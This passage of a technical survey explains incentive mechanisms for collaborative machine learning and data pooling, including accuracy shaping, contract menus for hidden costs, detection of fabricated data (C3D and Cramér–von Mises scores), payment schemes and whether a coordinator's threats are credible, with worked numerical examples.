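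The high-cost agent gets a model with an accuracy of 0.64, although the coordinator has one with an accuracy of 0.88 that is free to copy. If the coordinator gave the better model to agents who contribute 43 data points, low-cost agents would also stop at 43 and have a utility of 0.84. The inferior model deters low-cost agents from posing as high-cost ones, so only honest high-cost agents receive it. The coordinator avoids carrying out the threat only when it knows the agents' costs.

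The high-cost agent's utility is 0.30 in every row, so it loses nothing by that measure. The customers or patients who depend on its model do lose, because they never get the better model that was meant to justify taking the agents' surplus.

When the coordinator knows agents' costs, it can threaten them with a worse model and never have to produce it. When it doesn't know their costs, it must routinely give a worse model to agents whose 43 points have just shown that they told the truth about their costs. By then it would lose nothing by giving them a better model, but low-cost agents who expect it to do so will stop at 43 points next time.

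The coordinator can choose corners other than 43 and 280. For every 7 points it takes off the low-cost agent's requirement, it can ask the high-cost agent for 1 more, because a low-cost agent with a better deal is less tempted to pose as a high-cost one. This exchange brings in more data only if high-cost agents outnumber low-cost ones by more than seven to one. If they do, the coordinator should continue the exchange until it asks everyone for 73 points. Everyone then receives the full model, as in the last two rows, and the low-cost agent is 0.21 better off than it would be alone. Economists call this gain an *information rent* because the agent keeps it only when the coordinator cannot see its type. The high-cost agent earns none, since posing as a low-cost agent would only require it to collect more.

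### A menu for many types

*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem for any number of cost types. The coordinator knows the number of agents and how common each type is, but not each agent's type. It publishes a menu with one option per type, each stating how many data points an agent must contribute and which model it gets in return. Each agent picks an option, and the coordinator wants the pooled model to be as accurate as possible on average.

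The menu must be individually rational and feasible, as before, and every agent must also like the option meant for its type at least as much as any other. Feasibility is harder to ensure because the coordinator writes the menu before it knows how many agents will be low-cost, and therefore how good the pool will be. A reward is therefore a list of accuracies, one for each possible mix of types. With ten agents and five types, there are 1,001 mixes.

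Wang and colleagues replace each list with a single number, the reward's average value to the agent. This turns the task into a convex optimisation problem, which standard numerical methods can solve. They then convert the answer back. If an option's average reward is 80% of the full model's average value, the agent gets a model worth 80% of whatever the full model turns out to be worth. They prove that this conversion loses nothing.

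Most of the comparisons between options are also unnecessary. With five types, there are twenty ways for an agent to prefer another type's option, but Wang and colleagues show that it is enough to make each type indifferent between its own option and that of the next higher-cost type. The contributions then determine the rewards. The highest-cost type gets just enough to break even, and each lower-cost type gets the reward of the next higher-cost type plus its own cost for every additional point. Plotting rewards against contributions gives the bent line of the four-piece schedule, with one segment per type.

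When the coordinator can observe costs, its best strategy is again to give every agent the full model and ask each for as much data as it will agree to contribute. When costs are private, only the lowest-cost type is guaranteed the full model. Lower-cost types contribute at least as much data as higher-cost types and receive models at least as good, and the highest-cost type gains nothing from taking part. The best menu now also depends on whether the coordinator cares about accuracy or the amount of data. Extra points improve a small pool more than a large one, so a coordinator that cares about accuracy does better to avoid a menu that collects a lot of data when low-cost agents happen to be numerous and very little when they are not.

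In the numerical work, a perfect model is worth 100, and agents have a cost of either 0.02 or 0.01 per data point. Working alone, a high-cost agent would collect about 716 points and have a model worth 69.6, while a low-cost agent would collect about 1,149 points and have a model worth 75.6. Under the best menu, both types contribute more and receive better models than they would alone, for every group size from 2 to 100. As the high-cost type becomes more common, the best menu is more likely to have a single option for everyone, which gives low-cost agents a rent. Hidden costs harm the pooled model most when the group is small and the two types are about equally common.

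The results are less clear-cut with five types and ten agents. In one scenario, every type would train a model alone, and the cheapest type contributes less under the contract than it would by itself, partly because a higher requirement would lead it to choose the option meant for the neighbouring type. In another, no type would start alone, and the contract still produces a decent model. In a third, the most expensive type's cost per point is 500 times that of the cheapest. It contributes 104.3 points and receives a model worth 52.2, which Wang and colleagues offer as evidence that small players can gain from collaboration. But at 0.5 per point, those data cost the agent 52.15, so its net gain is close to zero, even though it could not have built the model alone.

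They also ask what happens when costs are private and there is no contract, and conclude that no equilibrium with positive contributions exists. If no agent would collect data when nobody else did, everyone contributes nothing, and otherwise there is no equilibrium at all. This conclusion rests on an unusual definition of equilibrium, which requires a contribution to be the best choice both for an agent deciding alone and for all agents of its type deciding together. No positive contribution meets both conditions, because agents who decide together take account of the benefit to one another and collect more. Under the ordinary definition, in which each agent decides alone, their model has an equilibrium, and some agents collect data in it whenever at least one would do so if nobody else did. Private costs without a contract then lead to familiar free riding.

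### Keeping people out of something that is free to copy

A data pool is a public good from which the coordinator can exclude people. Economists including Hervé Moulin, Martin Hellwig and Peter Norman have studied such goods. Exclusion can occur at equilibrium there too when people's valuations are private.

Suppose a database costs 55 to build and nothing to copy. Of 100 people, 60 value access at 1 and 40 value it at 0.5, so its total value is 80. A coordinator that knew each person's valuation could charge everyone slightly less than that, cover the cost and let everyone in. If it doesn't know, people who value access at 1 will claim to value it at 0.5. Charging everyone 0.5 raises only 50, which doesn't cover the cost, while a fee of 1 raises 60 but excludes 40 people whom it would cost nothing to serve.

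The coordinator can do better by selling half the database for 0.25 and the whole of it for 0.75. People with the high valuation gain 0.25 either way, so they may as well buy the whole, and the revenue is 55. The other 40 people get only half of a database that already exists, for the same reason that the high-cost agent above gets an accuracy of 0.64, except that they pay money and the agent contributes data. If the database cost 50 or less, a fee of 0.5 would cover it and everyone could have the whole database, which corresponds to asking every agent for 73 points.

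Data quality, like cost, can be private information. *Incentivizing Data Collaboration* considers a platform that wants both an accurate estimate and revenue, but only the agents know how good their data is. The best mechanism that makes them report honestly sets a quality threshold for each agent. An agent that reports a quality above its threshold gets the estimate, at a price that depends on how relevant the other agents' data is to that agent. An agent that truthfully reports a quality below its threshold gets no estimate. When agents can also work to improve their data, each has reason to work harder if the others do, which weakens the usual temptation to slack off.

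A coordinator that relies on agents to report their own data quality may end up with no pool. In *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024), each agent's samples deviate by some amount from the population that everyone wants to learn about, and only the agent knows by how much. A benevolent coordinator that could see these deviations would admit everyone to the coalition but collect data only from the agents with the best samples. If it instead applies the same scheme to the quality that agents declare, an agent can get the model without contributing data by declaring poor quality. At any pure Nash equilibrium (one in which agents don't randomise), the coalition is then either empty or consists only of the agent with the worst data. The paper compares this with the used-car market, where owners of good cars withdraw because buyers can't tell which cars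 are good. Payments can restore the coalition, and statistical checks on the data can do so with high probability.

### Agents who want different data

So far every agent has wanted the same estimate. Cancer registries in different countries may pool records on a rare cancer, but each is responsible for its own population. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2023) models such agents. The agents all fit one linear model, which predicts an outcome from a set of characteristics. Each agent can sample only the combinations of characteristics found in its own population, and cares only about predictions for that population. It chooses how many samples to take and which combinations to sample.

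Statisticians summarise what a dataset reveals about such a model in an *information matrix*. Several criteria reduce this matrix to a single score, including the average variance of the predictions, their largest variance, and the *D-criterion*, which is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant. Huang and colleagues consider agents who all receive the full model unconditionally and face the same cost per sample. They find that, among the standard criteria, only the D-criterion guarantees that these agents will sample the different populations in the proportions that a statistician designing the whole study would choose.

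An extra sample from a patient group raises the agent's own D-score and the whole study's D-score by exactly the same amount, which for small additions is the current variance of the prediction for that group. An agent choosing which of its groups to sample next therefore makes the same choice the statistician would.

The agents collect samples in the right proportions, but the total is small. With d coefficients to estimate and a cost of c per sample, they collect d/c samples between them, the same number a single agent would collect for itself if it could sample every group. Huang and colleagues prove that if two agents can sample the same groups, the one with the higher cost contributes nothing. An agent also contributes nothing if another agent can cover its groups more informatively at the same cost or less, because the better-placed agent has no reason to stop before the other has enough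 data.

The coordinator threatens to withhold data from agents that contribute too little. It first computes the contributions that would give the most information while leaving every agent at least as well off as it would be alone. If an agent falls short, the coordinator trains that agent's model on only a random fraction of the pool. The fraction is e^(−cs/r), where s is the number of missing samples, c is the agent's cost per sample and r is the number of independent directions in which its population varies. With a cost of 0.01, two directions and 20 missing samples, the fraction is about 0.90, so the agent loses about a tenth of the data. That lowers its score by 0.2, which cancels what it saved by not collecting the samples, and it also loses the information those samples would have added. Under this rule, the only equilibrium is for every agent to contribute the full amount.

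All the agents then receive the full model, and Huang and colleagues call the mechanism "merely a deterrent". They use this to answer the practical objection that training a separate model for each agent would be expensive, since nobody has to train the extra models unless someone falls short. If someone does, the coordinator can save work by handing over a version of the full model from partway through training. In a small simulation with two agents and three groups, the rule elicits more data than unconditional sharing at every setting they try.

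These agents differ in cost, population and the data they can collect, yet the threat of punishment is never carried out in equilibrium. This is possible because the coordinator knows each agent's costs and groups, which the rule takes as given. As under accuracy shaping, the agents end up no better off than they would be alone. If one were better off, the coordinator could ask it for another sample, which would add information and harm nobody else.

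### Incentives, participation and efficiency together

*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) examines how bad outcomes can be without a coordinator when agents want different data. Each agent collects as little data as it can while keeping the error on its own population below a set limit, with a set degree of confidence.

In a version of their example, 98% of Alice's population is one type of case and 2% is another, and Bob's proportions are the reverse. Both want an error below 1% with 95% confidence, so both need data that include each type. If each contributes one record, the two records cover both types with a probability of at least 96%, which is enough. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 149 records to be 95% sure of including her rare type. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Procaccia and colleagues show that an equilibrium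 as good as the two-record one does not always exist. In some settings there is no equilibrium without randomisation, and in others even the best equilibrium costs more than cooperation by a factor that grows without limit as the error tolerance shrinks.

A coordinator that could dictate contributions would still have trouble finding the cheapest set, because the exact problem is NP-hard even for a single agent. One method comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum, but it requires knowing each agent's population, which agents may misreport in order to be asked for less. Refunding every agent's collection costs, plus or minus a fixed sum, removes this incentive. Each agent then doesn't care how much it has to collect, wants only its accuracy limit met, and does best by reporting honestly whatever the others do.

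For two agents, they show that under certain conditions this is the only payment rule of its kind that works, and they conclude that some outside budget or cost sharing is unavoidable. The fixed sum can be a fee. Alice and Bob would each need 149 records alone, so each would willingly pay the price of one record, and these fees would cover the refunds. In general, though, the fee an agent will accept depends on how much data it would need alone, and therefore on its private information.

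Alkarmi and colleagues reach a more favourable result with payments that sum to zero. In their model each agent's data has a different usefulness to each other agent. They prove that the Externality mechanism, besides being efficient, leaves nobody worse off than working alone, provided that no agent's data harms another and some technical conditions hold. An agent working alone collects data until the last point is worth just what it costs. In the pool it uses at least as much data, and for each point it in effect pays what the last one is worth to it there, which is no more than the cost of collecting a point alone. When agents differ, payments based on the Shapley value can leave an agent worse off than working alone, even if everyone's data is useful to everyone else.

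The departures from reciprocity can be large. In one of their three-agent examples, one agent receives 39% more than its Shapley value and another receives 20% less. The mechanism also gives a weaker incentive guarantee than that of Procaccia and colleagues, under which agents do best to report truthfully whatever the others report. Alkarmi and colleagues' guarantee holds only at a Nash equilibrium of the game in which agents propose contributions and prices. They compute that equilibrium directly in their simulations and leave open how real agents would find it.

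An agent's data can also make other agents' models worse, for instance because a hospital records cases under a different protocol or adds noise to protect its patients. The mechanism charges agents for this harm. An agent whose data does the others more harm than good ends up worse off than it would be alone, so it prefers to leave, and the group is better off without its data. This works only if the charge reflects the harm, which is difficult to arrange if agents can disguise what they submit.

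## When agents can submit fabricated data

The coordinator in all of these mechanisms counts data points to decide whom to exclude, how good a model to return, or, under the contract of Hakim and colleagues, how many points two agents swap. An agent that can invent points can reach any such count without collecting data, as the free rider did with 20 made-up numbers in the 25-agent example.

Chen and colleagues consider the problem with and without fabrication. Where regulation stops agents from inventing or altering data, as it may for hospitals and government bodies, an agent can only choose which of its real points to send. The exclusion rule is then enough to reach the efficient outcome. Without such regulation, an agent can send anything. For example, it could collect three points, fit a normal curve to them and submit 17 more drawn from the curve. Each of the 17 would look plausible,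 so inspecting them one by one would not reveal the fabrication.

But the 17 extra numbers contain no new information about the true mean. Chen and colleagues build their mechanism, Cross-Check and Corrupt based on Difference (C3D), on this fact.

### Cross-check and corrupt

The coordinator publishes the whole procedure in advance. The agents collect and submit their data, and the coordinator then does the following for each agent:

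1. It pools the other agents' 480 points and draws 20 of them at random as a clean sample.
2. It takes the mean of the agent's submission and the mean of the clean sample, and squares the gap between them.
3. It multiplies the squared gap by a constant, α², which is about 28.3 in this example. The result is a variance, and the coordinator adds random noise of that variance to each of the other 460 points.
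4. It gives the agent the 20 clean points, the 460 noisy ones and the variance of the noise.

The agent then averages all its data points, weighting each by one over its variance. A clean point has a variance of 100, and a noisy one has 100 plus the variance of the noise.

Suppose an agent's own 20 points have a mean of 52 and the clean sample has a mean of 49. The squared gap is 9, so the noise has a variance of about 255. A noisy point then has a variance of 355 and is worth 0.28 of a clean one, so the 460 noisy points are worth about 130 clean ones. With its own 20 points and the clean sample, the agent has the equivalent of 170 clean points and an expected squared error of 0.59. With 500 clean points, the error would be 0.2.

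The coordinator compares each submission with a sample of other agents' data, which stands in for the unknown true mean. It reveals the variance of the noise because it has to plan for agents who use their data well. If it assumed that agents would take a plain average, it would have to keep the noise low to leave them with usable estimates. An agent that weighted its data points properly would then lose less accuracy than the coordinator intended and could collect less data.

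The noise an agent gets back doesn't depend on how many points it sends, so an agent with ten real points gains nothing by adding ten invented ones. If it draws them at random, they will probably move its mean further from the truth. However, the check misses simple duplication. An agent that sends each of its ten points twice has the same mean and gets the same noise, while the other agents' pool now contains ten copies that look like new data. Honesty is still an equilibrium because the agent doesn't gain from this, but the rule doesn't discourage duplication.

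### Why honest collection is an equilibrium

Suppose the other 24 agents are honest and one agent has already collected its data. If it submits the data unchanged, the gap between its mean and the clean sample's mean is equally likely to be positive or negative. Shifting the data moves the centre of the gap's distribution away from zero. The agent's error grows with the size of the gap in either direction, so its expected error is lowest if it doesn't shift the data.

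To prove this, Chen and colleagues consider an agent with a rough initial guess of the true mean, then make that guess steadily vaguer. At each stage the agent does best to shift its data slightly towards the guess before submitting, and the shift shrinks to zero as the guess becomes uninformative. Their formula also gives the size of the shift when the guess is informative. For example, an agent with 20 points and a guess it expects to be off by about 10 would do best to move its numbers about 5% of the way towards the guess. Exact honesty therefore depends on agents knowing nothing about the mean beyond their own data.

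It remains to show that the agent wants to collect 20 points. When an agent collects n points, the noise it receives has an average variance of α² × (100/n + 100/20). The first term in the brackets comes from the agent's own sampling error and the second from the clean sample's. The table gives the agent's loss when the others all collect 20 points and submit them honestly.

| Points the agent collects | Average variance of the noise | Error | Collection cost | Loss |
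|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sends invented numbers) | unlimited | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 708 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 425 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 283 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 236 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

In the first row, the invented numbers could be any distance from the truth. Chen and colleagues measure worst-case error, so the noisy points are worthless here and the agent has only the 20 clean ones.

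With clean data, a 21st point would be worth only 0.0004 to the agent that collects it but would cost 0.01. Collecting more points also reduces the noise an agent can expect, and Chen and colleagues choose α so that, at exactly 20 points, the total gain from one more point equals its cost.

### Honest agents are punished too

Every agent in this equilibrium does what the coordinator asks, yet the coordinator still adds noise to 460 of the 480 points each agent receives. An honest agent's mean and the clean sample's mean each differ from the true mean by chance, with a variance of 5, so the expected squared gap between them is 10. With that gap, the noise has an expected variance of about 283, compared with 100 for the data. The expected noise variance is always more than twice the data variance, whatever the size of the group, because α² is always larger than the number of points each agent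 collects.

Each agent's loss is 0.74 instead of 0.4, and the losses sum to about 18.5 instead of 10. Agents that behave in the same way can also have different errors. An agent whose mean happens to match the clean sample's gets almost clean data and an error close to 0.2. On average, about one of the 25 agents has a gap of more than 6.3 between the two means, which gives it an error of at least 1.29.

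Chen and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most twice the minimum. In the efficient pool, each agent's loss is half error and half collection cost. Under C3D the collection cost stays the same and the error at most triples, so the loss is at most 3/2 + 1/2 = 2 times the original. The error nearly triples in very large groups, where the noise has on average about twice the variance of the data, so a noisy point has about three times the variance of a clean one. With 25 agents, the total loss is 1.85 times the minimum.

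The coordinator can't simply reduce the noise, because the noise has to fall fast enough as an agent adds points to make the 20th point worth collecting. Noise proportional to 1/n that falls fast enough at 20 points is still large at 20 points. The part of the noise that comes from the clean sample's sampling error doesn't help with incentives, because the agent can't influence it.

In small groups, the check adds more loss than it prevents. With four agents or fewer, C3D drops it and gives everyone all the data, since free riding by four agents raises the total loss only 25% above the minimum. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, C3D also has a higher total loss than unconditional sharing in groups of five to nine. With ten or more agents its total loss is lower, and the gap widens as the group grows, because C3D's total loss rises with the square root of the number of agents while the loss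 from free riding rises linearly. With 25 agents, the total loss is 18.5 under C3D and 26 under unconditional sharing.

Exclusion could be harsh without hurting honest agents because the coordinator could count exactly, so an agent that sent 20 points was never at risk. A check that depends on chance cannot avoid punishing honest agents, and agents who watch one another imperfectly over many rounds face the same difficulty. The coordinator's commitment is also harder to keep. Under exclusion, the coordinator is tempted to relent only if an agent breaks the rule. Under C3D, it must resist that temptation every time the mechanism runs, because a coordinator that trusts the equilibrium knows that every gap it sees is due to chance and that it could cut the total loss to 10 by handing over clean data.

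Chen and colleagues show that the total loss can be brought arbitrarily close to the minimum when agents have to accept the coordinator's estimate, as when a server installs a finished model on their devices. The designer does this by making the noise rise more steeply with the gap. Noise that rises with the fourth power of the gap instead of the square falls about twice as fast when an agent adds points, so about half as much noise provides the same incentive. With steeper noise, honest agents usually get nearly clean data but occasionally get a terrible estimate. An agent that can make its own estimate would ignore very noisy data, so the rare severe punishments would deter it less.

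### Who checks the cheapest agent?

C3D assumes that all agents have the same costs and collect the same amount, so there is always plenty of data to check each submission against. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and also lets agents estimate several means at once, some of which only certain agents can sample cheaply.

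When agents' costs differ, it is cheapest for the agent with the lowest cost to collect all the data. But if three agents have costs of 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per point, the first would have a loss of about 4.2 if it collected everything for the group, compared with 3.6 if it worked alone, so it would refuse. Even a division of labour that it would accept leaves it collecting most of the data, so there is little data from the other agents to check its submission against.

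Clinton, Chen and colleagues therefore have some agents with high collection costs collect more data than efficiency requires, partly so that their data can serve as a check. Agents who would do nearly as well alone get back only the mean of their own data. If one of the conditions for the check fails, the coordinator drops it, the agent with the lowest costs collects what it would collect alone, and everybody gets the result. Under favourable conditions, the total loss is at most eight times the minimum that leaves nobody worse off than working alone. In the worst case, it can exceed that minimum by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of agents, and the researchers prove that no mechanism can avoid this.

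They also ask whether an agent could have a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on the others being honest too. Under any such mechanism, every agent's loss is at least half what it would be alone, whatever the others do. The same limit applies to any mechanism that guarantees joining is safe however the others behave. In the 25-agent example, no agent's loss could then fall below 1, while C3D, which requires agents to rely on one another, achieves 0.74.

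### Comparing whole datasets

Comparing means works for normal data with a known variance. Other data can have the right mean and be wrong in every other respect, and text and images have no obvious mean. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng et al., 2025) compares entire distributions instead.

The Cramér–von Mises test is an old statistical test of whether two samples come from the same source. At each observed data point, it computes the share of each sample at or below that value and squares the difference between the two shares. It then adds up the squares.

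Clinton, Zeng and colleagues turn this into a score between 0 and 1 for each agent. The coordinator picks one point at random from the other agents' data and finds the share of their remaining points that lie at or below it. It then uses the agent's submission to predict that share. The score is the squared error of the prediction, so lower is better. If the true share is 70% and the coordinator predicts 64%, the agent's score is 0.0036.

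The prediction is the important change to the original test. Everyone starts with the same prior, which says how likely each possible distribution is, and the coordinator uses the agent's data to make the best prediction that the prior allows. An agent cannot improve the prediction by falsifying its data, because the coordinator would then be working from false information. More real data lowers the expected score, except in trivial cases where an extra observation adds no information.

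In one of their simulations, each data point is a yes or a no, and the probability of a yes is unknown. A dishonest agent pads its data with either fair coin flips or draws based on the frequency of yeses in its own sample. At least one kind of padding improves the agent's result when the coordinator uses the plain Cramér–von Mises test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (which uses only the largest difference between the shares) or the difference in means. Fair coin flips pull a sample towards one half, the prior average in this simulation. The same pull towards an initial guess appears in Chen and colleagues' proof. Under the new score, both kinds of padding make the agent worse off because the coordinator has already taken the prior into account.

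For text and images, the coordinator uses a neural network to turn each item into several hundred numbers, scores each number separately and averages the scores. Computing the best prediction is impractical for such data, so Clinton, Zeng and colleagues use a simpler version that needs no prior. It compares the shares in the agent's own data, possibly combined with some of the other agents' data, with the shares in the remaining data.

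They tested it on questions that people had written about Wikipedia articles. The dishonest agent doubled its dataset with questions generated by Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model. With 500 real questions, the honest score averaged 0.0003 and the dishonest one 0.0011. With 2,500, the averages were 0.00003 and 0.0005. An experiment with photographs of flowers, padded with pictures from an image generator, gave similar results. The standard tests also detected the fakes in both experiments, so these results do not show that the new score is needed for such data. They also do not show how well it would work against a much stronger generator. A large model trained on most of Wikipedia contains information about the data that is in neither the agent's sample nor the coordinator's prior, and the proof doesn't cover an agent that uses such a model.

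The guarantee for the prior-free version is also weak, because its limit on how much an agent can gain by lying is at least as large as the honest agent's expected score. Agents gain by lowering their score, which can't go below zero, so no agent could gain more than that even without the guarantee.

### How much do truthful agents lose?

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues also use the score to decide how much of the others' data each agent receives. Let V be the value to an agent of all the others' data, and v the value of its own. An agent with a score of L gets a random subset of the others' data worth (1 − αL)V. The coordinator sets α to (½ − v/(2V)) divided by the expected score of a truthful agent. This α is unrelated to the constant in C3D.

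The expected score then cancels out, so a truthful agent loses (½ − v/2V) × V = (V − v)/2 on average. It ends up with (V + v)/2, midway between the value of the others' data and the value of its own.

An outcome midway in value between an agent's own data and the others' data can be worth far fewer points than the midpoint between the two amounts. For example, if an agent has 20 points and the others in the pool have 480, the accuracy formula from the earlier sections, with a ceiling of 0.9 and a difficulty of 1, gives an accuracy of 0.45 for the agent's own data and 0.81 for the others' data, so the agent can expect 0.63. About 55 points would give that accuracy, so the agent has in effect lost nearly nine tenths of the others' data. If value rose linearly with the number of points, the agent would get 250 points on average and lose a little under half.

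Truthful agents do not need to lose this much. The agents in this part of the paper already have their data, so they spend nothing more by reporting it truthfully, and the proof works for any positive α. With α = 1 and continuous data such as measurements, a truthful agent in a pool of 25 with 20 points each would lose less than 1% of V on average. The penalty has to be large only when it must also persuade agents to pay for collecting data, as in C3D.

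The printed rule also calls for data with a negative value if αL exceeds 1, which can happen because the score varies by chance. In the example, this happens whenever an agent's score is more than about 4.5 times the expected score, as an honest agent's sometimes will be. The coordinator could give such agents nothing, but the value an agent receives would then no longer fall linearly as its score rises, and the proof relies on that linearity.

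### Rewards from a hidden test

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the coordinator keeps a validation set that the agents never see. For every possible group of agents, it measures how much more probable the validation set becomes once a model has learned from the group's data. Each agent's reward is its Shapley value, or a similar average, computed from these measurements.

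Duplication, which C3D does not detect, tends to backfire here. Three copies of the same records make the model overconfident, and its predictions are penalized when they don't match the validation set. Sim and colleagues tested duplication and four other strategies, including sending only half the data and adding wrongly labelled records, on tasks such as predicting heart disease. Honest submission earned the highest average reward on every dataset. It lost this advantage when they added enough noise to the validation set, and an agent could then sometimes earn more by sending noisy data or only some of its records.

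If the coordinator has no validation set, it can set aside part of each agent's data and use it to test the others. It must not test an agent on its own records, since the agent could make the held-out part match the rest. With this method, fabricated data can again lower honest agents' rewards. When one of three agents added wrongly labelled records, some of them ended up in the test data, and the two honest agents' rewards fell.

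Another problem is that the coordinator can give only a limited reward, whether in money or model quality. Sim and colleagues show that honesty remains the best policy if the coordinator fixes the scale of the rewards in advance, but their proof fails if the scale depends on what agents submit. A simple cap also weakens the incentive to be honest. In one experiment, an honest agent and an agent that sent three copies of its data both reached the cap, so the honest agent had no advantage.

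### When payments can replace withheld data

Punishing an agent by withholding data or adding noise to the data it receives hurts that agent and helps nobody. If the coordinator fines the agent instead, someone else gets the money, so punishing honest agents can cause almost no overall loss.

*Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a market in which a broker pays contributors for data and sells it to buyers. The broker reduces each contributor's payment in proportion to the squared difference between the mean of that contributor's data and the mean of another's. The broker knows the average deduction when both are honest, and adds that amount back as a fixed sum. Honest contributors therefore lose nothing on average, though any one of them may gain or lose by chance.

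The same idea would work in the 25-agent pool. The coordinator gives every agent clean data, charges each one 0.04 times the squared gap between its mean and the mean of another agent's 20 points, and pays each a fixed 0.4. An honest agent expects a squared gap of 10, so its expected charge equals the payment. An agent that collects only ten points saves 0.1 but expects to pay 0.2 more. Each agent's expected loss is back at 0.4, compared with 0.74 under C3D.

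Payments that balance on average still have to be funded in each run. In Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy's market, the buyers absorb the difference, paying less when the two means are far apart, and the broker passes on exactly what it takes in. In a pool without buyers, an agent's fine would have to go to someone whose data played no part in the comparison. If the fine went to the agent used for the comparison, that agent would profit from making the first look dishonest.

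Honest agents must also be able to bear bad luck. In the market, the cheapest contributor collects all the points but one, and the second cheapest collects the last one as a check. This gives the highest total gain of any mechanism in which contributors report truthfully in equilibrium, but it also makes payments vary widely. In the running example, the cheapest contributor would spend about 5 on collecting 499 points. The charge would average about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 3,500, because a single observation is a very rough check. The fixed sum cancels the average but not the variation, so an honest contributor could end up owing the broker hundreds of times what the data cost to collect. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy allow such negative payments, but note that if several contributors share the lowest cost, dividing the work evenly among them makes payments much steadier.

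A buyer who cannot collect money from contributors can still pay them less. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues divide a fixed budget into equal shares and reduce each contributor's share in proportion to its score. Contributors never owe money, and the buyer never exceeds the budget and keeps whatever it withholds. If contributors bear the cost of collecting data, the share must be large enough, and the score sensitive enough, that each additional genuine data point raises a contributor's payment by at least the cost of collecting it.

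Even with payments, a mechanism can deter an agent from fabricating data only if at least one other agent is honest. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that if a mechanism gives every contributor a strategy that is best whatever the others do, nobody collects any data. An agent whose partner has collected nothing can invent numbers at no cost, and the broker has no real data to compare them with.

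Where regulation keeps hospitals from fabricating data, the coordinator can go back to counting records, so hospitals that cannot use payments do not have to rely on noise. A shared register whose members do misreport, as banks sometimes do about their borrowers, needs some check on the records themselves.

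## Would the coordinator carry out the threat?

Even a coordinator that can spot every invented record has little reason to punish anyone if the pool runs only once. By the time it knows who contributed less than they should have, the agents have already paid for their data, and giving the free rider a copy of the pooled data costs nothing and takes nothing from anyone else.

A coordinator that wants the lowest total loss will therefore relent, which lowers the total loss by 1.79 in the 25-agent example. But if agents expect it to relent, they free ride from the start, and the total loss rises from 10 to 26. If the coordinator could commit to punishing before the agents chose, it would, giving up the 1.79 reduction to avoid the increase of 16.

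Accuracy shaping makes relenting even more tempting for the coordinator. Suppose one agent stops at 100 data points while the other 24 collect 198 each. Under the rule, that agent gets an estimate with an error of 1, although the pooled data could give it one with an error of 0.02. If the agent is a carmaker, the worse estimate means its passengers ride in less safe cars. A road-safety agency that set up the rule to protect those passengers would find this punishment very hard to carry out.

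### What the papers mean by "credible"

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the server does what it announced. They check that it could, but not whether doing so would still be in its interest after an agent contributed too little data.

In the accuracy-shaping papers, a "credible threat" is large enough to deter and binds the coordinator. It need not pass Selten's test of subgame perfection, and it fails that test when the coordinator cares about the agents. The theorems are still correct, but they assume that the coordinator will carry out the threat, which is what "credible" usually means.

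Commitment can also be partial. *Time-consistent implementation* (2024) studies governments that suffer a loss if they depart from an announced rule. Full commitment is the case in which they never depart. One source of such a loss is embarrassment. The article cites economist Michael Woodford's advice that policymakers should state a commitment publicly and so clearly that ignoring it later would be awkward.

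The same idea shows how much resolve a data pool needs. Suppose the coordinator cares about total loss but also suffers a cost, in the same units, if it breaks its own rule. It will then carry out a punishment only if the punishment adds less than that to the total loss. With the mildest punishments that work, the 25 agents can sustain these contributions:

| Coordinator's cost of breaking its rule | Points per agent | Total loss |
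|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 7.3 | 15.5 |
| 0.10 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 0.192 | 20 | 10 |

If the punishment were exclusion, the cost of breaking the rule would have to exceed 1.79 before anyone believed the threat.

*Time-consistent implementation* reports that in many games an arbitrarily small cost is enough to reach the best outcome that is already time-consistent, meaning one that the government would still go along with when the time came. The efficient data pool is not time-consistent, so a tiny cost brings the agents only slightly above 4 points.

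### Teams that share everything

Economists met the same problem in the theory of the firm. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) considers teams in which people can see what the team produces but not how hard each member works.

Suppose a team has four partners. Each day of work adds 100 to the team's output, and working *a* days costs a partner 5*a*² in effort. The efficient amount is 10 days each, because any work beyond that costs more than the 100 a day it produces. Output is then 4,000, each partner bears an effort cost of 500, and the surplus is 2,000. If the partners split the output equally, each keeps only 25 of every 100 it produces, so each stops after 2.5 days and the surplus falls to 875.

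No other rule for sharing the whole output deters slacking either. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) gives the proof, which also covers sharing rules with sudden jumps. Suppose one partner works 9.9 days instead of 10. It saves 9.95 in effort, so its pay has to fall by at least that much to deter it. Nobody knows who slacked, so the rule must cut all four partners' pay by about 10 each, or nearly 40 in total. But output has fallen by only 10, and the team has to pay out all of the remaining 3,990. At least one partner would therefore lose less than it saved by slacking.

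The team can get out of this by being willing to lose output. Each partner receives 1,000 if output reaches 4,000 and nothing if it falls short. A partner who works the full 10 days is left with 500 after its effort, while one who works any less gets nothing. If each partner expects the others to work, it works too, and the penalty never falls on anybody. (If each expects the others to stay at home, they all stay at home, so this rule has a bad equilibrium too.)

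Now suppose one partner works only 9.9 days. The team has 3,990 in hand and a rule that requires it to give the money up. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, writes that every member would like to repudiate the contract and share the output. If they do, each gets 997.5, and the slacker gains by slacking, ending up with about 507 instead of 500.

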